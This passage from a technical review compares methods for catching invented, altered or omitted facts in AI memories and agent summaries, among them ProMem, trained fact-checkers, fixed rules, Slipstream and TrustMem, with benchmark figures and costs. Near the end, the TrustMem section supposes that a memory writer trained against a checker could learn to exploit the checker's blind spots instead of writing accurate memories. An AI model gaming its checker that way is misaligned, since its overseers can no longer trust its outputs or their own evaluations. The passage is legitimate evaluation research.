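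On HaluMem, removing the fact check lowered ProMem's accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but raised the share of answers containing false information from 17.4% to 21.4%. Judging by the figures listed for other systems, the accuracy figure seems to cover only entries on subjects in HaluMem's reference list, as in *NLPG*. Many of the inventions may be in the other entries, which could explain why accuracy fell so little.

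ProMem's check flagged 8.4% of the items it examined when GPT-4o mini wrote the memories and 15.8% when Llama 3.1 8B did, but the researchers don't report how many flags were correct. When Llama both wrote the memories and answered the questions, ProMem was no more accurate (82.3%) than Mem0 (82.6%), which has no such check.

The main weakness is that the whole check relies on one turn. If the assistant asks "When are you moving?" and the user replies "Spring, if I get the job", neither turn alone entails that the user will move in spring if they get the job. The language model in step 5 is given only that same turn, and its instructions don't include the option of leaving a claim unchanged. The process is therefore likely to change or lose a sound claim that depends on two turns, as some in Liu and Zhao's sample did.

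Splitting a memory can hide a false link, so ProMem has a separate step in which a model generates a question about each suspected link, such as whether the user is learning a programming tool because they like the language. This step consults the conversation only if the stored memories don't already answer the question, so it won't check a false link that a memory already contains.

### Trained fact-checkers

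ProMem's entailment model is an old one, and newer checkers can compare a claim with a whole document. The main public test for them is LLM-AggreFact, which asks whether a document logically supports a statement, as LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 collections with human labels. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

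Random guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, the five best published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two unnamed commercial decision models and their own product, which combines those two with a general-purpose model. The product checks each part of a claim separately and counts evidence against the claim only when two models agree. The table shows their results converted to false acceptance and retention.

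| Checker | False acceptance: all collections | Retention: all collections | False acceptance: interview summaries | Retention: interview summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 33.4% | 89.1% | 52.9% | 97.7% |
| Decision model B | 33.7% | 88.4% | 57.0% | 96.9% |
| GauntletScore | 22.8% | 81.9% | 41.9% | 91.3% |

Averaged over all the collections, these results are much better than those of Liu and Zhao's checkers, which accepted 59–90% of unsupported memories. But the two decision models accepted more than half of the unsupported claims in summaries of interviews, one of the formats closest to memory writing. They accepted 35–39% in summaries of meetings and 63–67% in long summaries of news articles.

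If 200 of 1,000 proposed memories were unsupported, model A, at its average rates, would leave 8.6% of the stored memories unsupported. At its rates on interviews, it would leave 11.9%. The best of Liu and Zhao's checkers would leave 13.6%.

GauntletScore accepts fewer unsupported claims, but it also rejects more supported ones. Its biggest gain was on the news summaries, where reading one sentence at a time often exposed a single wrong detail. But that collection has only 57 unsupported claims, and Hobbs and Hinson sell the product. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general-purpose model alone did about as well as the full product, accepting 20.5% of the unsupported claims and 79.7% of the supported ones.

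Several results suggest that these scores won't carry over directly to memory. Model A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% for sources under 200 words to 74.7% for those of 800 words or more, and many conversations are far longer. Trained checkers can also do poorly on unfamiliar subjects. In *FISCAL* (2025), the checker MiniCheck-7B reached only 58.6% accuracy on a set of financial claims, and further training on financial examples raised this to 62.6%.

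In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B scored between 66.7 and 89.8 on the collections in LLM-AggreFact, but it accepted more than 80% of the unsupported memories in Liu and Zhao's test. The prompts also differed, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap.

Ambiguous and mislabeled examples also limit what can be concluded from the benchmark's scores. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an earlier review that found 9.1% of examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark ambiguous and 6.6% mislabeled.

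### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen applied a decision model called Jev, one of the five leaders on LLM-AggreFact, to the summaries that agents write during compaction. Each time the agent writes a summary, a program splits it into entries and uses a keyword search to find related passages in the apps' outputs. Jev receives all the entries and passages in one request. For each entry, it returns the probability that the entry contains information from an app's output or the previous summary, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

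The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. In the last column, the agent's own model replaced Jev.

| Tasks and agent | Full history | Ordinary summary | After deletions by Jev | After deletions by the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
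| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

Jev's deletions raised the share by between 2.1 percentage points (two of 95 tasks) and 8.9 points (15 of 168). The average success rate of single runs rose less, by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings, and fell by one point in the fourth. The method therefore seems to make agents more consistent without helping them solve many new tasks.

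In three of the four settings, using the agent's own model as the judge gave worse results than deleting nothing. Both judges deleted similar shares of entries, but the agent's model was less consistent. When Min and Chen repeated a set of requests five times, its verdict varied on 8.6% of entries, while Jev's varied on 2.1%.

Surprisingly, deletion helps even though entries without a source were correct about as often as entries with one. This is probably because the agent can still read the user's original request, and goes back to it when the program deletes the summary's distorted version. Deletion would be much riskier in an assistant's memory, where the entry may be the only remaining record of what the user said. Min and Chen didn't test conversations with several user messages, in which the earlier messages would also have to count as sources.

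Nearly 60% of the deleted entries came from the sections for to-dos and pending requests. Min and Chen don't report what happens if the summary omits those sections, so it's hard to tell how much Jev's judgment adds. They also examined ten AppWorld tasks that the agent solved every time with deletions and at most once without them. They could trace the failures without deletions to an unsupported entry in only four of the ten.

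The method can still keep wrong entries and delete useful ones. It keeps an entry that draws the wrong conclusion from a real result, because the entry cites a source. In one task, the program deleted a useful note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

### Fixed rules

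A hedge or a "not" is often a visible word, so an ordinary program can notice when it disappears. Kwon built FACTWASH on this idea. For each sentence in a memory, the program finds the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then looks for seven problems:

- The source denies something that the memory asserts.
- The memory drops a condition, such as "if the job comes through".
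- The memory drops a hedge, such as "might".
- The memory no longer identifies who made the claim.
- The memory drops a date.
- The memory keeps a conclusion but drops the figures behind it.
- The memory keeps a total that no longer matches its parts.

If the program can't match a sentence to the source, it reports the sentence as uncheckable instead of passing it.

Kwon compared these rules with two Claude models on 44 memories that an extraction model had written, 20 of them bad. The models judged whether each memory would mislead a later reader. A second set contained 46 examples with unusual phrasing, written to defeat the rules. Precision and recall in the table refer to finding bad memories.

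| Checker | Real memories: precision | Real memories: recall | Unusual phrasing: precision | Unusual phrasing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | – | – |

On the real memories, these figures imply that the rules let through one bad memory but rejected seven of the 24 good ones, keeping 71%. Sonnet let through ten bad memories and rejected one good one. The judges' explanations for their misses were often that the memory preserved the "core fact". A different prompt might have produced better results.

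This comparison favours the rules, because Kwon chose their settings using the same collection of memories and wrote the conversations to contain hearsay. Kwon also classified 20 bad memories from such conversations and found that only 11 had lost a hedge, attribution, negation or condition. If these are the same 20 bad memories as in the comparison, as the matching number suggests, the rules flagged at least eight of them without detecting the error that made them bad.

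A stricter test used memories that a model had written from the archived emails of Enron, a former energy company. Kwon labeled 101 of these without seeing which ones the rules had flagged, and 94 of the labels were usable. Of the 29 bad memories, 27 were invented, wrong or inferred, and only two had lost a qualification that the rules check for. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, but the memory read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". The rules can't detect this error because the memory didn't drop a hedge. Only about a third of the memories that the rules flagged were bad (a precision of 0.34).

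Kwon's separate model-based detector for inventions caught only 8 of those 27 email memories. It also flagged 8 of 13 memories from mem0. Two of those eight were real inventions, but five had only replaced words such as "yesterday" with dates.

All the email results depend on one person's labels. When Kwon labeled 40 of the memories again without seeing the first labels, the two rounds agreed on 70% (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results therefore give a rough idea of which errors are most common, but not precise rates.

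The rules work best for meanings that a language has few ways to express. On sentences that other researchers had labeled, Kwon's word lists found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Adding forty phrases raised recall from 25% to 92% on the examples that had inspired them, but the expanded list caught only 14% of a new set. Three more rounds of additions raised that to 29%.

Some errors also leave no distinctive word to look for. "Alice can access the test server" might become "Alice has server access", which implies broader access than the source describes. Kwon tried a rule that flagged dropped modifiers such as "test", but it also flagged 86 of 89 acceptable memories, because ordinary shortening often drops modifiers.

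Letting a model look for problems the rules had missed didn't help on real memories either. The model raised three new warnings, all of them wrong.

### Looking for missing facts

None of the checks described so far can find a fact that the memory leaves out. ProMem has a separate completeness check for this. One model writes a first draft of the memories, and another independently groups the conversation by topic and lists the main events. The system converts each event and each draft memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each event is to each draft memory. If no draft memory has a similarity above 0.6 to an event, the system adds that event to the draft. The fact check then examines the added events along with everything else.

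The check for missing events had a much larger effect than the fact check. Without it, ProMem's recall fell from 81.4% to 69.5%, and the share of correct answers fell from 63.4% to 58.5%. Accuracy barely changed. When GPT-4o mini wrote the draft, the check found 80 of 682 events missing.

Even so, nearly a fifth of the reference memories remained missing. The second list can reveal only facts that the second model extracted, and both models may miss the same remark. The comparison is also coarse, so given "User might move to Lyon" and "User is moving to Lyon", it would probably treat one as covering the other. The system that Ha and colleagues tested also makes an extra pass for missing facts.

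### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

An agent's next steps give direct evidence of what it needs. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to check summaries during compaction. When the history reaches a set length, the system starts writing a summary but lets the agent continue from the full history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps in a web search or four in a programming task. It took those steps without seeing the summary, so they provide an independent test of it.

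A judge model reads the summary beside the new steps and gives two scores from 0 to 10. One measures whether the agent is pursuing what the summary lists as unfinished, and the other whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on. If the average is at least 7, the system accepts the summary. Otherwise, it repairs the summary using the judge's explanation and the agent's recent steps. The agent then continues with the summary followed by the exact text of its new steps.

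Comparing what an agent does next when given the summary with what it does when given the full history can reveal omissions. In one real failure, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people. It had partly verified Tom, the correct answer, and hadn't yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. A check of the summary's claims would have found nothing wrong, since neither name had been verified. But an agent working from the full history would go on to verify Tom, which would expose the omission.

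Omissions accounted for about 90% of the compaction failures that Chen, Pan and colleagues found. The rest involved false or altered information, sometimes combined with an omission. In one case, an instruction to remove a function's calls from one file became an instruction to remove them everywhere.

Slipstream was tested with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, with compaction starting at three lengths for each model and type of task. The table shows the range of results.

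| Tasks | Success with ordinary compaction | Success with Slipstream | Gain in percentage points | Summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 20.4–38.0% | 29.2–40.6% | 2.6–8.8 | 5.4–8.5% |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 46.7–55.3% | 48.7–58.0% | 1.3–4.6 | 1.0–3.5% |

Letting the agent continue while the summary is written doesn't explain the gain, because when the system did this but accepted every summary, it succeeded on programming tasks about as often as with ordinary compaction. The judge can also be a small model. With judges of two or three billion parameters, programming success was still 4.8 to 9.8 points higher than with ordinary compaction. Comparing a summary with a few concrete steps is probably easier than deciding in general whether it is good enough.

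Rejecting a small share of summaries can affect many tasks because each task may involve several compactions. The programming histories were very short, with compaction starting at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the gains might differ in systems that compact less often.

The comparison can't catch an error whose effects appear later. On web searches, every deviation that the researchers traced to a bad summary appeared within two steps. On programming tasks, 88% appeared within three steps and 96% within six.

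The judge also doesn't see the original history, so it can't detect an invented fact unless the agent's next steps conflict with it. Averaging the two scores also lets a summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for its facts pass with a 7, although the judge's instructions define a 4 as missing key information, "which could cause confusion after adoption".

There is less later behaviour to compare when checking an assistant's long-term memory, because the conversation may end as soon as the system writes the memory, and the user may not need an omitted fact for months. A system could keep the conversation and recheck the memory when the user returns to the subject, but none of the studies described here tests this.

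### Training the writer with the checker

Training with a checker can also help a writer make fewer errors. In TrustMem, built by Yang, Paul and colleagues, a model scores each memory update on whether it covers the important new information, preserves what was valid in the old memory, and adds only what a source supports. During training, the writer, a version of Qwen3-4B, proposes eight updates for the same material. If the best and worst scores differ by enough, training makes the best update more likely and the worst less likely. The score is also a small part of a broader reward for correct answers, valid edits and short memories. After training, the writer works without the checker.

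Removing the checker's part of the reward lowered the average score on the validation tasks from 66.3 to 58.7. Using the checker's scores only as a reward, without ranking the alternatives, gave an average of 60.3. The ranking therefore seems to matter, which fits the researchers' concern that the checker's absolute scores may be unreliable.

Yang, Paul and colleagues also report large reductions in each type of error compared with the best rival system for that type. The rivals' error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

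| Major error | Updates affected with TrustMem | Updates affected with the best rival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | about 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Corruption (alteration) | 0.14% | about 0.7% | 79.1% |
| Hallucination (invention) | 0.01% | about 0.02% | 50.0% |

The fall in omissions is substantial. The halving of inventions could reflect very few cases, because the rate was already about two in 10,000.

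GPT-4o mini found these errors using criteria almost identical to those in the checker's prompt. HaluMem is a more independent test. On it, the trained writer captured 56.7% of the reference memories, with an accuracy of 67.8%, and missed nearly half of the updates. Its reported rate of false answers was 6.1%, but its published shares of correct, false and incomplete answers add up to only 74%. For most other systems they add up to about 100%, so the 6.1% can't safely be compared with their rates.

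A writer trained this way may learn to pass the check rather than to write accurate memories. If the checker usually accepts false links between true facts, as Qwen did in one of Liu and Zhao's tests, training would do little to discourage them, and the reward for brevity might even encourage the writer to join separate facts. Training with such a checker could therefore make these errors more common, whereas using it to screen memories before storage would only let them through. A judge with the same weakness would miss these errors, so its results would show a fall in errors.

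Yang, Paul and colleagues didn't test whether the trained writer had learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. The writer did score highest on a separate benchmark of memory tasks (65.7 versus 59.2 for the next best), so it learned something useful beyond how to pass the checker. Human labels on a sample of its memories would be a more direct test.

### What the checks cost

Fixed rules are the cheapest option because they run as an ordinary program. Kwon's optional model call, which reviews only the memories the rules flag, costs about one cent per 100 memories. Small trained checkers can also be cheap. In one comparison, the checker in *FaithLens* cost $0.10 to run, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

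Some checks offset part of their overhead by saving tokens or time. Min and Chen's deletions shortened the summaries, which reduced the total tokens used by the agent and the summarizing model by 1.3–8.0%. Slipstream cut total running time by 11–40% because the agent no longer had to wait for each summary, but it needs spare computing capacity to run the agent and the summarizing model at the same time.

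TrustMem needs the most computing up front. Training took about two days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1,500 chip-hours, but the finished writer needs no extra call for each memory. The table compares the designs, although their resource use is given in different units.

| Design | Reported cost | Can it find omitted facts? |
|---|---|---|
| ProMem's full process | 4.3 model calls and 21 seconds per session | Yes, through its separate completeness check |
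| Trained fact-checker | $0.10 for *FaithLens*, against $15.30 for GPT-5.2 | No |
| Deleting entries without a source | $1.20–1.50 per 1,000 tasks for the judge | No, and it can create omissions |
| Fixed rules | No model calls, or about one cent per 100 memories with the optional model | Only lost details such as hedges, attributions, conditions and dates |
| Slipstream | Judging and repairs take under 1% of running time | Yes, if the agent needs the fact within the next few steps |
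| TrustMem | About 1,500 chip-hours of training | During training, but it doesn't check later memories |
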